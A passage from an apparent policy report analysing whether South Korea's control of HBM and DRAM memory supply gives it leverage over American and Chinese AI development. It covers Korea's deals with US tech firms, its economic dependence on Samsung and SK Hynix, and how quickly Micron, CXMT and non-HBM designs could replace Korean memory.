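Rogers concludes that a middle power must meet three conditions to have meaningful leverage. It must control an asset that the leading powers cannot easily replace. Cutting off access to that asset must harm the leading power more than the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand escalation, whether in the same supply chain or in another area, for as long as the dispute matters. Rogers does not apply these conditions to memory chips, but they are well suited to them.

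Korean suppliers would be easier to replace than ASML, which has no American rival in EUV. SK Hynix and Samsung compete with Micron, which would be the obvious recipient of American money and orders if Korean supply became unreliable. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a chokepoint's power depends on more than market share. It also depends on the size of buyers' stocks, how long they need to approve a new supplier and how long that supplier needs to build factories. By those measures Korea is stronger than Micron's existence suggests, because Micron could not quickly fill the gap.

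Seoul would also have to control two competing companies, and the Dutch government had trouble controlling one. It worked closely with ASML, and the two sometimes joined calls with the Americans as a team. Yet the scale of ASML's 2023 sales to China surprised the government, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded Wennink in person. In Korea, an informal request for restraint would give each firm a reason to wait for the other to go first, because customers can switch quickly, as Samsung's recent gains at SK Hynix's expense have shown. A legal order binding both firms would remove this problem, if Seoul has the power to issue one.

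Korea does better on relative cost, mainly because a halt in memory shipments would do damage sooner than a halt in lithography deliveries. Chipmakers can keep using the lithography machines they already own, at least while someone services them. But every new accelerator needs new memory, so a halt in HBM shipments would cut accelerator output as soon as stocks ran out. American companies have also committed large sums on the assumption that accelerators will arrive. Brookings puts expected capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at over $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI infrastructure. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that a memory shortage could undermine Washington's central aim of speeding up AI and exporting it.

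Bernstein's estimates for the third quarter of 2026 imply that the two Korean firms were selling HBM at a rate of about $65 billion a year. American companies have more than ten times as much at stake, with $700 billion of investment, but the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Korea's. Korea would therefore lose more relative to national income even if all of that investment stalled. It would not all stall, because companies could keep building and keep using the chips they have.

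The shortage of ordinary memory could tip the balance towards Korea, since the two firms could make up much of the lost HBM revenue by selling conventional DRAM. Russia had no such option when it lost its European gas customers after invading Ukraine in 2022. Drezner recounts that policymakers on all sides had believed the pipelines gave Moscow structural power over Europe. Europe found other suppliers at some cost, while Russia could not redirect its gas without new pipelines that would take at least a decade to build. Korean memory is easy to ship and has many buyers, though in a glut Korea would be closer to Russia's position.

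Some evidence suggests that the shortage already protects Korea. In November 2026 Washington proposed tariffs on industries with excess capacity but left out memory chips, even though it named Korea's chip industry as one of those industries (이, 2026, *美 "삼성·SK하이닉스 D램 지배력, 정부 지원 결과"…호남 반도체 증설 정조준*). It probably left memory out partly because a tariff on scarce chips would have raised costs for American buyers. But the protection is limited. Within two weeks, Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that the Trump administration was threatening Samsung and SK Hynix with higher tariffs unless they expanded production in the United States.

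Korea's weakest point is its ability to withstand escalation. Washington already applies its foreign direct product rule to Korean HBM bound for China, and it could restrict the tools and software that the memory factories need. Washington showed restraint toward the Dutch because the administration at the time valued cooperation with allies for its own sake, and Korea cannot assume that later administrations will. Outside the chip industry, the Netherlands could look to the European Union for trade and to many NATO members for defence, while South Korea's only treaty ally is the United States and it faces a nuclear-armed North Korea.

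## The view in Seoul that memory should buy access, investment and growth

South Korea's reliance on American protection helps explain why its government offers memory rather than threatening to withhold it. At a summit in San Francisco on 24 July 2026, President Lee Jae Myung told American technology executives that Korea would be a "trusted manufacturing base" and a "reliable supply chain partner", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's ambitious AI vision*. In return, Seoul wants AI processors, investment and a stronger position with Washington. This approach makes memory harder to use as a threat, because it depends on Korea's reputation for reliability, which even a hint of a cut-off would damage.

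### Embedded leverage

*Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026), calls what Korea hopes to gain "embedded leverage". Korean companies take part in the American AI industry in as many ways as they can. SK Hynix and Samsung sell HBM to Nvidia, Samsung also supplies it for Google's own AI chips, and Hyundai develops robots and self-driving cars with American technology. The more things American companies rely on Korea for, the harder Korea is to replace, which lets Seoul bargain for security commitments and advanced technology. The government also pays for Korean companies to develop their own AI models by 2027, so that the country does not depend entirely on American or Chinese ones.

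Draudt-Véjares and Lee list orders, partnerships and processors as the gains from this strategy, but no change in American policy. The strategy does not involve telling Washington how to regulate AI. They write that being essential "does not mean dominance or guiding the greater power", and they describe the result as "potential future bargaining power". They also regard Korea's lead in memory as a near-term advantage, because Micron is trying to catch up. If Seoul waits to use its bargaining power, the lead may disappear first.

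They also warn of entrapment. Korea is the smaller partner, and Washington could pull back from the region or demand more for its support after Korea has committed itself. Each deal makes leaving harder, because Korean data centres built around Nvidia processors would lose much of their value without American supplies and software. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, has pointed to the 1980s, when American pressure held back Japan's chip industry. President Lee has tried to reduce the risk by courting other partners. Chanlett-Avery and Lee, of the Asia Society, describe a series of visits in 2026 to China, Japan, India and several south-east Asian countries as a hedge against an unpredictable Trump administration.

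The strategy has support outside the governing party. Kim Sung-han, national security adviser under the previous, conservative president, argues in CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* that the United States is the brain of the AI revolution and Korea much of its body. Kim wants the White House and the Korean presidential office to hold a permanent dialogue on AI, energy and chips. Some critics want Korea to go further in the same direction. CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* warns that a country whose companies do not control standards and platforms will remain "ultimately substitutable", however good its products are.

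Korea also depends on Japanese suppliers to make its memory. Shin-Etsu supplies a large share of its silicon wafers, and DISCO has over 90% of the world market for the machines that grind and cut wafers, according to Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea Wants the Full AI Stack. Canada Can Help*. Japan could therefore interrupt Korean HBM production with export restrictions like those it imposed in 2019.

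### The bargains of 2025 and 2026

The main deals began in October 2025, around the Asia-Pacific summit that Korea hosted in Gyeongju. The American and Korean governments signed a memorandum of understanding on a Technology Prosperity Deal, which promised cooperation in areas ranging from AI hardware to standards. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told President Lee that the company would sell 260,000 of its latest processors by 2030, mostly to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver. IVA's *Global Outlook* describes the Nvidia deal as a purchase by Korea, whose benefit was a secure place in the queue for scarce chips.

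In December 2025 Korea joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries with important roles in the chip supply chain. The other members are Japan, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* describes the founding declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduced no new chip policy. It matters because Washington distinguishes between allies, which help build the technology, and clients, which only buy it. Allies would get priority in a crisis. Joining therefore improved Korea's position, but Washington still sets the rules and decides how closely each member must align with it.

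The San Francisco summit produced much larger figures. President Lee brought the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver to meet those of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Broadcom. *삼성·SK, 빅테크와 1375조 반도체 동맹…'AI 3대 프로젝트' 가동* (송, 2026) reports that the presidential office announced $950 billion of semiconductor cooperation over five years, with $750 billion for SK and $200 billion for Samsung. That averages $190 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, the two companies were already earning more than $500 billion a year from DRAM, on an annualized basis. Much of the $950 billion is therefore probably sales they would have made anyway.

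The accounts also differ on what the total includes. The presidential office described SK's $750 billion as long-term memory supply. But the science ministry listed SK's agreement with Nvidia alone at $500 billion, and that covers data centres of up to two gigawatts as well as memory (서, 2026, *샌프란시스코서 글로벌 AI 투자 이니셔티브…9500억 달러 반도체 협력*). The ministry put no figure on SK Hynix's agreement to supply memory to Microsoft.

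| Date | Agreement | Announced size | Form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Technology Prosperity Deal | – | Memorandum between governments | Draudt-Véjares and Lee |
| October 2025 | Nvidia processors for Korea | 260,000 by 2030 | Pledge by Nvidia's chief executive | Draudt-Véjares and Lee |
| October 2025 | Samsung memory for OpenAI | – | Letter of intent | Draudt-Véjares and Lee |
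| December 2025 | Pax Silica | – | Non-binding declaration | Real Instituto Elcano |
| July 2026 | Samsung and Broadcom: memory and chip production | $200 billion, 2026–2030 | Memorandum | 송 |
| July 2026 | SK and American buyers, including Nvidia | $750 billion over five years | "Cooperation"; legal form unclear | 송 |
| July 2026 | Naver with Nvidia and the investor Brookfield | $10 billion | Investment agreement and supply contract | 서 |

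Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, said that "cooperation" meant a kind of long-term purchase contract and that the Korean companies had in effect secured firm orders. That is a generous description of Samsung's deal with Broadcom, which is a memorandum, a form of agreement that usually leaves both sides free to withdraw. The Korea Times reported calls for specific figures. Only Naver's agreement in the table has a clear supply contract, and it is worth about 1% as much as the others and falls outside the $950 billion. Samsung's long-term supply agreements with ten customers are better evidence of how much Korean memory is already committed.

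Most of these bargains are with companies, which limits what Korea can get from them. Nvidia gave SK priority for its newest systems and agreed to invest $1 billion in Naver. But Nvidia cannot guarantee Korea's defence, lower a tariff or bind the US government to a rule on AI. Seoul would have to bargain with Washington for those, and its memory chips have so far gained it much less there.

### How much of Korea depends on two firms

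Semiconductors made up 43.8% of Korea's exports in June 2026, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. By November their share had risen to 51.8%, or $63 billion of a record $122 billion, according to official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. The growth rates imply a share of about 28% a year earlier. Chips accounted for three-quarters of the increase in exports over that year, and the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, wants to develop other sources of growth, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026).

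Bernstein's estimates for the third quarter imply HBM sales of about $5.4 billion a month, less than a tenth of the value of November's chip exports. Korea would therefore lose much more from a general fall in AI spending than from losing HBM sales alone, because AI data centres also drive the price of ordinary memory. Even a modest drop in demand could reverse much of the recent rise in prices.

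The national budget is becoming more dependent on Samsung and SK Hynix. In September the finance ministry forecast tax revenue of 478.6 trillion won ($353 billion) for 2026, up from 373.9 trillion in 2025, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). It put the two firms' combined operating profit at 638 trillion won, seven times the 2025 figure and a third more than the state's tax revenue.

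Companies pay much of the tax on a year's profits in the following year. Samsung and SK Hynix paid only 11.2 trillion won of corporate tax in the first half of 2026, as The Korea Times (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1*. Park (2026) reports in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027* that the finance ministry expects 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax from all companies in 2027, which would exceed income tax for the first time since 2012. The government plans to spend at least 800 trillion won in 2027, a record, according to *Korea set to draw up 'super budget' of over $578 bil* (Jun, 2026).

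A chip slump has caught Korea unprepared before. Corporate tax revenue fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024, contributing heavily to a budget shortfall. The government now plans a "Future Fund" to save some of the revenue from good years. A large enough fund could also help Seoul endure a trade dispute, though it isn't intended for that.

The stock market is even more concentrated. Samsung and SK Hynix made up nearly half the value of the Kospi, Korea's main share index, on 20 November, down from a peak of 59%, according to *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market* (Choi, 2026). The index had fallen about 47% from its June record, against 18% for America's Nasdaq. When President Lee mentioned the recent fall in share prices at his dinner with the executives in San Francisco, Huang replied that they would go up again.

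Many Koreans are exposed to the two firms through their pensions. In October the National Pension Service, the public pension fund, owned 7.84% of Samsung and 7.32% of SK Hynix (潇湘, 2026, *存储双雄”血崩之际*). *국민연금도 '삼전닉스' 폭락 직격탄…3분기 182조 증발* (도, 2026) reports that the fund's large Korean shareholdings lost 182 trillion won between the end of June and 15 October, and that the two chipmakers accounted for 72% of the loss. The share prices in that report imply that the two stakes made up about 16% of the whole fund in June and still about a tenth in October.

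When the Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November, investors saw a greater chance of restrictions on AI data centres. The Kospi fell 5.28% on 5 November and 6.02% the next day, about 11% in total (박, 2026, *AI發 '우려'에 '공포'로 반응하는 코스피…삼전·닉스 쏠림 우려 현실로*). Investors were also worried about credit risks and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership that month, so fear of restrictions may not explain all of the fall. Still, the fall suggests that a Korean government calling for limits on AI should expect voters to blame it for similar losses.

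The harm to Korea would depend on the kind of limit. A cap on the computing power used to train a single model would still let companies buy memory to run existing models. A halt to new data centres would do much more damage. A government that wanted to protect both memory sales and safety would have reason to prefer the cap, though investors might react before distinguishing between the two.

### Chaebol and ministries

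In the 1970s the Korean government chose which industries to build and directed money to them. By the 1990s it was organising joint projects between companies, universities and research institutes. One of these made Korea the first country to commercialise CDMA, a mobile-phone standard. Draudt-Véjares and Lee say that ministries now set broad goals and work out the details with the large business groups. Because the founding families still control Samsung and SK, a president can negotiate with a few people who can commit their whole group.

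On 29 June 2026 President Lee announced an investment programme of more than $576 billion in chips, data centres and robotics. Samsung and SK Hynix agreed to build new memory factories in the south-west. In return, the companies need electricity, water and permits. The chip cluster at Yongin, south of Seoul, will need 15 to 16 gigawatts but has less than two gigawatts of local generating capacity. Under agreements that the government, the state power company and the chipmakers signed in August, the cluster will not have its full supply until 2041. Control of the grid gives the government influence over where and how fast the companies expand, but not over who buys their chips.

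The companies also have influence, as a dispute over tax credits showed. In December 2022 the National Assembly raised the credit for large companies' chip investments from 6% to 8%. The finance ministry had resisted a larger increase because it would reduce tax revenue. Industry groups complained that rival countries offered more, and President Yoon Suk Yeol ordered a review. Within two weeks of the vote the ministry proposed 15%, and the Assembly approved it in March 2023. Samsung and SK Hynix were the main beneficiaries.

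The state has also prevailed over a chaebol in the memory industry. After the 1997 financial crisis, President Kim Dae-jung's government pressed the largest groups to exchange businesses and reduce their debts. LG did not want to give up its memory company, LG Semicon, but gave in after its creditor banks threatened to cut off credit. Hyundai Electronics, which later became SK Hynix, took over LG Semicon in 1999.

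That method would be much less effective in 2026, because the chipmakers can pay for a lot from their own profits. Seoul can still set conditions on public money and contracts. It eliminated Naver from its competition to build a Korean AI model because the company had used a component from China's Alibaba. But making the two chipmakers give up their best customers would be much harder than disqualifying a company from a state programme.

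The government would struggle to use the pension fund's shares as another source of power over the chipmakers, because the fund is too large to sell them easily and a sale would put pensioners' savings at risk. The fund suspended its usual rebalancing in January 2026, which let its Korean holdings grow as prices rose, and in May it raised its target for Korean shares from 14.9% to 20.8% of its assets. The opposition accused the government of propping up the market before local elections, which the fund's chairman, Kim Sung-joo, denied. *National Pension Service sees losses mount as Korean stocks plunge* (Lee, 2026) reports Kim's statement that under the old rules the fund would have had to sell more than 800 billion won of shares a day, over a tenth of the Kospi's trading.

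The fund can also vote its shares, but in 2015 it used them to back a disputed merger that strengthened the Lee family's control of Samsung. Courts later convicted a former health minister of pressuring the fund to support the merger.

Unions are a third party to these negotiations. The chipmakers have long wanted their researchers exempted from Korea's 52-hour limit on the working week. Unions opposed the exemption, and the National Assembly left it out of the special semiconductor law it passed in January 2026, which provides other support for the industry. The Korea Times was still calling for the exemption that summer. Unions and owners are likely to agree on memory sales, however. In September 2025, SK Hynix promised its workers a tenth of its operating profit as bonuses, so they too would lose money if the government restricted exports.

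### AI safety and the sale of memory

The Korean government works on AI safety, but separately from its memory deals. It hosted an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and was a founding member of the network of national AI safety institutes announced there. In September 2025 President Lee chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI and called for a shared principle of "responsible use", according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*. The science ministry also has a memorandum with Anthropic on AI safety, according to Ramage's *What the San Francisco AI Summit Means for U.S.-Korea Tech Cooperation*. Korea's AI law, the AI Basic Act, is separate from both this work and the memory deals.

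None of the six agreements on the science ministry's San Francisco list makes the supply of memory conditional on how the buyer develops AI. Anthropic's safety memorandum with the ministry is separate from its summit agreements, which were to work with SK Telecom on data centres and with Samsung's software company on new markets and training engineers. Kim Sung-han's proposal for the alliance includes common "democratic AI standards" that Korea and the United States would promote together, but it does not involve Korea withholding chips to obtain them.

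A commentator has proposed using Korea's economic weight to slow AI. In February 2026 an opinion piece in The Korea Times urged Korea to help lead a coalition of middle powers, arguing that the United States and China were too deadlocked to coordinate a slowdown. It said middle powers could bring governments together without seeming to seek dominance, and that they had "the collective market leverage to make standards stick". This is close to the case for a middle-power treaty. An official who took up the proposal would have to explain to Korean companies why they should risk their largest market.

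In San Francisco, the American executives in turn asked the Korean government to keep up the pace of its AI policy and to speed up permits for data centres. According to Kim Yong-beom, President Lee answered that the government would pay attention to speed.

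## Could AI developers do without Korean memory?

Seoul's leverage depends on how long buyers would need to replace Korean memory. Chinese developers have already had to start, because Washington restricted sales of advanced HBM to them in December 2024. American developers have not had to, and they could not replace Korean HBM within a year. They could replace much of it within three years if they or their government committed the money early. Beyond that, there is no technical reason HBM must be made in Korea.

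### The first year

Only Micron could help American developers in the first year. It had 18% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but it has more DRAM capacity than that share suggests. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that by the end of 2026 Micron will be able to process about 385,000 DRAM wafers a month, against 720,000 at Samsung and 595,000 at SK Hynix. If HBM takes 22% of the three makers' wafers, as TrendForce forecast, it uses about 374,000 a month. At similar yields, Micron could therefore in principle make all the world's HBM by giving up nearly all its ordinary DRAM. If Seoul stopped only HBM supplies, ordinary memory need not run short, because the Korean makers could switch about 300,000 wafers a month from HBM to ordinary DRAM.

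In practice Micron could not convert its lines that quickly. Making HBM requires machines that etch holes through the silicon, fill them with metal, grind the wafers thin and bond the dies, and plants to stack them. Micron's new HBM packaging plant in Singapore was due to open in 2026, but the Singapore Economic Development Board said the plant would not add much capacity until 2027.

Samsung's recovery shows how fast an established maker can grow. Its share of HBM revenue more than doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the market grew rapidly, so its HBM sales probably rose about fourfold. But Samsung already had large memory factories and mainly needed customers to approve its chips. Micron already has that approval but is short of capacity, which takes longer to fix.

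Customer approval is also slow. An accelerator designer tests a supplier's stacks for speed, heat and reliability, first alone and then beside the processor, because one bad stack can ruin an expensive package. Samsung finished developing its 12-layer HBM3E in early 2024 but reportedly did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025. Samsung had already made HBM for years, so a newcomer could easily need longer. A supplier that a customer already uses should win approval faster, but according to Tom's Hardware, even Micron will need customers to approve the output of its new American factory after the factory produces its first wafers.

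### New plants, and what they could replace in three years

Micron expects that factory, in Idaho, to produce its first wafers in mid-2027 and a second Idaho factory to do so in late 2028, with New York to follow, according to Futurum's *Micron’s $250B U.S. Investment Finds Its Edge on Korea’s Memory Juggernaut*. The Next Web's *Micron breaks ground on $9bn Hiroshima expansion to chase AI memory demand* (2026) reports that the company is also spending ¥1.5 trillion ($9.3 billion) to expand its Hiroshima factory, where it will make HBM. Equipment will start to arrive there only in the second half of 2028, according to TrendForce's *Micron Breaks Ground on Hiroshima Fab Expansion* (2026). Because production will need approval and will start gradually, only the first Idaho factory is likely to supply much HBM before 2029.

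The table shows how much DRAM capacity, of all kinds, Wang and colleagues expect the four largest makers to add. The last column is the sum of the others.

| Maker | End of 2026 (thousand wafers a month) | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720 | 50 | 110 | 880 |
| SK Hynix | 595 | 60 | 90 | 745 |
| Micron | 385 | 90 | 115 | 590 |
| CXMT (China) | 350 | 70 | 80 | 500 |

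Micron's present share implies that it uses roughly 67,000 wafers a month for HBM. If it also used all the capacity it adds in 2027 and 2028 for HBM, it would reach about 270,000 a month, nearly three-quarters of what the whole industry uses for HBM in 2026. Demand will have grown by then, so American developers would still be short of memory, but they would be far better off than in the first year.

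Micron has no plan to do this because ordinary memory currently earns more per wafer. The Korean firms are also expanding, and on these forecasts their share of the three established makers' capacity would fall only from 77% to 73% by the end of 2028. Korea will therefore keep its position if buyers follow the market, but it could lose much of that position if they decide to pay to become independent of Korean memory.

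The Korean firms' own American projects would be of limited help. SK Hynix, which stands to receive more than $450 million in American subsidies according to CSIS, announced its Indiana plant in 2024 as a packaging plant. It would stack dies made in other factories, and SK Hynix's are mainly in Korea. A Korean ban that covered dies as well as finished stacks would soon leave the plant idle. Samsung designed its large new plant at Taylor, Texas, for processors and other logic chips rather than memory.

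Beyond three years, where HBM is produced depends on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. Futurum estimates that the industry must increase its DRAM and HBM wafer capacity by 79% by 2030 to meet demand. Much of that capacity has yet to be built, and governments can influence where it goes. The American government has awarded Micron more than $6 billion, and CSIS reports that federal support should raise the share of Micron's memory made in the United States from under 2% to 10% over the next decade. That share is still small, but American developers could also escape a Korean ban by using memory made in Japan, Taiwan or Singapore.

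### What Chinese makers can supply

China's main hope is CXMT, which investors and the city of Hefei set up in 2016. It began with patents and documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired engineers who had worked at American and Korean firms. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue, but it still struggles with HBM.

Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that in late October CXMT expected to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Its yield was 20–30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix. One source told the agency that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3. CXMT's best product is therefore nominally one generation behind the HBM4 that the Korean firms sell, but about two behind in performance.

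Several Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the memory in August and hoped to use it in products in 2027, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported that no Chinese maker had reached volume production by late November.

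Both main stages of HBM production, making the dies and stacking them, cause losses. For an eight-layer HBM3 stack, which is easier to make than HBM3E, Wang and colleagues assume that CXMT's yield is 35% for making the dies and 70% for stacking, or about 25% overall. HBM dies are larger than ordinary ones and have to perform better, and export controls keep CXMT from buying some of the best equipment. During stacking, dies can crack, warp or fail to bond.

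CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues expect it to use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, which would raise its share of the world's HBM wafers from 1% to 12%. But if its yield stayed at 25% while other makers achieved 70%, 12% of the wafers would give it less than 5% of the working HBM.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry into HBM. Ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM and a better margin, and the prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. But state investors own more than 30% of the company, and Wang and colleagues expect the government to push it towards HBM whether or not that is profitable.

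### Huawei's own-brand memory

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, sells its newest chips with memory under its own brand names, HiBL 1.0 on the Ascend 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 on the 950DT, and does not say who makes it. The research group Epoch AI concludes that the 950PR's memory is probably not HBM. The memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the memory on Huawei's previous accelerator, and a purported photograph of the package shows it too far from the processor for HBM. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large amounts.

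The 950DT's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second and is probably HBM. In its model, Epoch AI assumes that most of it comes from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC, and that smugglers supply the rest. It expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Only 240,000 of them would use Chinese HBM, while 750,000 would use the slower memory. The others would use foreign HBM, mostly from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year.

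Epoch AI measures output in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that went on sale in 2022. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. In a very optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, Huawei would still make only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. By then, better memory supply would have exposed a second weakness, the lower speed of Huawei's processors.

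China therefore cannot match American output without Korean memory, but it has already lost legal access to most of that memory, so a Korean threat to stop selling would add little pressure. Beijing would greatly value an offer to resume sales, but Seoul is not free to make one. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

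### Seven million dies or seven million stacks?

AI Frontiers gave a more optimistic estimate of Chinese output in February 2026, predicting that Chinese makers would produce about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. It assumed that each accelerator would use eight stacks and that 70% of the packaged accelerators would work.

The calculation works only if "dies" means stacks. At eight per accelerator, seven million stacks would fill 875,000 accelerators, of which 70%, or about 612,000, would work. If the 7 million were really dies, and each stack needed eight of them, they would make only 875,000 stacks, enough for about 109,000 accelerators, of which about 77,000 would work.

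AI Frontiers must therefore have calculated in stacks, but 7 million stacks looks much too high. Patel and colleagues had forecast about 2 million for 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. Epoch AI's 240,000 accelerators need four stacks each, or just under a million in total. Stacks for other Chinese designers would bring the total to perhaps 1.2 million, before packaging losses. A figure of 7 million dies would be closer to these estimates.

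Timing may explain part of the difference. CXMT is expanding quickly, so its capacity at the end of the year is far above its average for the year, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Accounting for both cut Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 accelerators is the better one for Huawei. It assumes four memory stacks per accelerator, and with eight, the same memory would serve only about 120,000.

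### Accelerators that do not use HBM

Developers could also replace HBM with another kind of memory. The fastest option is SRAM, which a foundry builds into the processor itself, so no memory company has to supply it. But SRAM typically uses six transistors for each bit, while DRAM uses one transistor and a capacitor, so very little SRAM fits on a chip.

The American firm Cerebras deals with this by making a single processor out of almost an entire wafer. Its WSE-3, announced in 2024, holds 44 gigabytes. Groq, another American designer, put about 0.23 gigabytes on each of its first chips and connected many of them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it would take four of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, 23 Cerebras wafers or more than 4,300 of those Groq chips.

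Such machines generate text very quickly because the weights are already next to the circuits that use them. Training is harder because it takes more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, to record both its value and how it is changing. A trillion weights would need 16,000 gigabytes, which would fill more than 360 Cerebras wafers. Cerebras avoids this problem by keeping the weights in a separate memory unit and sending them to the wafer one layer at a time. It used this method to train a family of language models released in 2023, but the largest had 13 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. No developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model without HBM.

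The other option is ordinary memory, such as LPDDR or the GDDR used in graphics cards, which is cheaper than HBM but slower. The lower speed matters little during prefill, when a model reads a user's request and can process many words at once, but much more during decode, when it writes the answer piece by piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode. Nvidia sells a graphics card that uses GDDR and has similar arithmetic speed and bandwidth to the 950PR.

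Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GDDR and LPDDR were unsuitable for leading language models, both for large-scale use and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. The 950PR suggests that they were too pessimistic about large-scale use, since a company can run prefill on one chip and decode on another. Their point about reinforcement learning is stronger, because the model must generate enormous numbers of attempts, which is decode work and needs bandwidth.

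Switching to ordinary memory would also do little to reduce a developer's dependence on Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix earn about two-thirds of the world's DRAM revenue, so a developer that changed from HBM to LPDDR might well buy the LPDDR from the same two firms. The change would get around a ban on HBM, but not a ban on all Korean memory. Only SRAM would avoid both bans, and it is the hardest to use for frontier training.

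### What a Korean stoppage would do

When memory is the scarce part, the number of accelerators that can be built depends on how many memory stacks are available and how many each accelerator needs. IFP, an American think tank, used this reasoning to estimate how selling Nvidia's older H200 to China would affect the supply of the newer B200. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200 uses eight, so if the supply of HBM3E could not grow, every 100,000 H200s would delay about 75,000 B200s.

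The same method gives a rough estimate of what would happen if all Korean HBM stopped for a year. Micron's 18% would continue. The table adds three assumptions one at a time: packaging plants and accelerator designers hold two months' supply, Micron could raise its average output over the year by half, and designers could reduce the memory in each accelerator by a third.

| Assumption added | New accelerators, as a share of a normal year |
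|---|---|
| Micron's output stays the same and nobody has stocks | 18% |
| Buyers have two months' supply | 35% |
| Micron produces half as much again | 44% |
| Newly made stacks have eight layers instead of twelve | 57% |

The last assumption is more realistic than it may seem. A shorter stack holds less data but can deliver it about as fast, because it can keep the same connections to the processor. Huawei lists the same bandwidth for the 96-gigabyte and 144-gigabyte versions of the 950DT. The shortage has already led Nvidia to consider as little as 192 gigabytes for the coming Rubin Ultra, a third less than on Rubin. But designers would have to test the change and might not finish within the year.

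A one-year stoppage would thus probably deprive the world outside China of between 40% and 65% of its new accelerators. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million in 2026. In a year of that size, Nvidia would sell roughly 2.5 to 3.8 million fewer if the loss fell evenly on all designers, though it could probably lose less by outbidding smaller rivals for Micron's memory. A stoppage would also narrow the American lead over China. Nvidia's total output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's, and on these assumptions the ratio would fall to between 9 and 15.

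Accelerators already in data centres, including the roughly 4.5 million that Nvidia sold in 2025, would keep running, and their owners could get more output from them. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, changing only the software raised an Nvidia system's text output nearly fivefold.

A stoppage of Korean memory supplies would probably affect the most advanced AI projects last. A developer that could not add computing capacity would have to divide its existing chips between serving customers and training its next model. If it thought the next model would decide the race, it would probably protect training and ration customers' access.

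### Why a threat speeds up substitution

A company that trusts its supplier buys the cheapest suitable memory, but if it fears a cut-off, it has reason to pay more for a second source as insurance. If losing Korean memory for a year would cost a cloud company $20 billion, and it sees a 10% chance of that each year, it should be willing to pay up to $2 billion a year to prevent the loss. It might pay Micron in advance for a new production line, or accept a higher price from a less efficient maker.

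A cut-off can greatly change what buyers will accept, as it has in China. At a yield of 25%, CXMT must start nearly three times as many stacks as a maker at 70% to get the same number of good ones. No customer with normal access to HBM would choose such a supplier. But Chinese designers pay several times the normal price for foreign HBM through unofficial channels, according to Reuters. CXMT can therefore sell expensive memory and learn from making it.

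A Korean threat would also help those who already want other suppliers. CSIS reports that Apple has argued for letting American companies buy Chinese memory for consumer devices while the shortage lasts. If phones and laptops used Chinese chips, Micron could put more of its wafers into HBM. Washington has resisted so far on security grounds, but it might see the risk differently if an ally were threatening its AI industry.

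A threat would not quickly produce new factories, though. High prices already give every maker a strong reason to expand, and Wang and colleagues see little room to go faster because factories take years to build. Buyers could not easily stockpile either, since Samsung has already sold all the HBM it can make in 2027. A threat would instead change who gets the next contracts and subsidies, and how much of the new capacity goes to HBM, with most of the effect coming from 2028 onwards.

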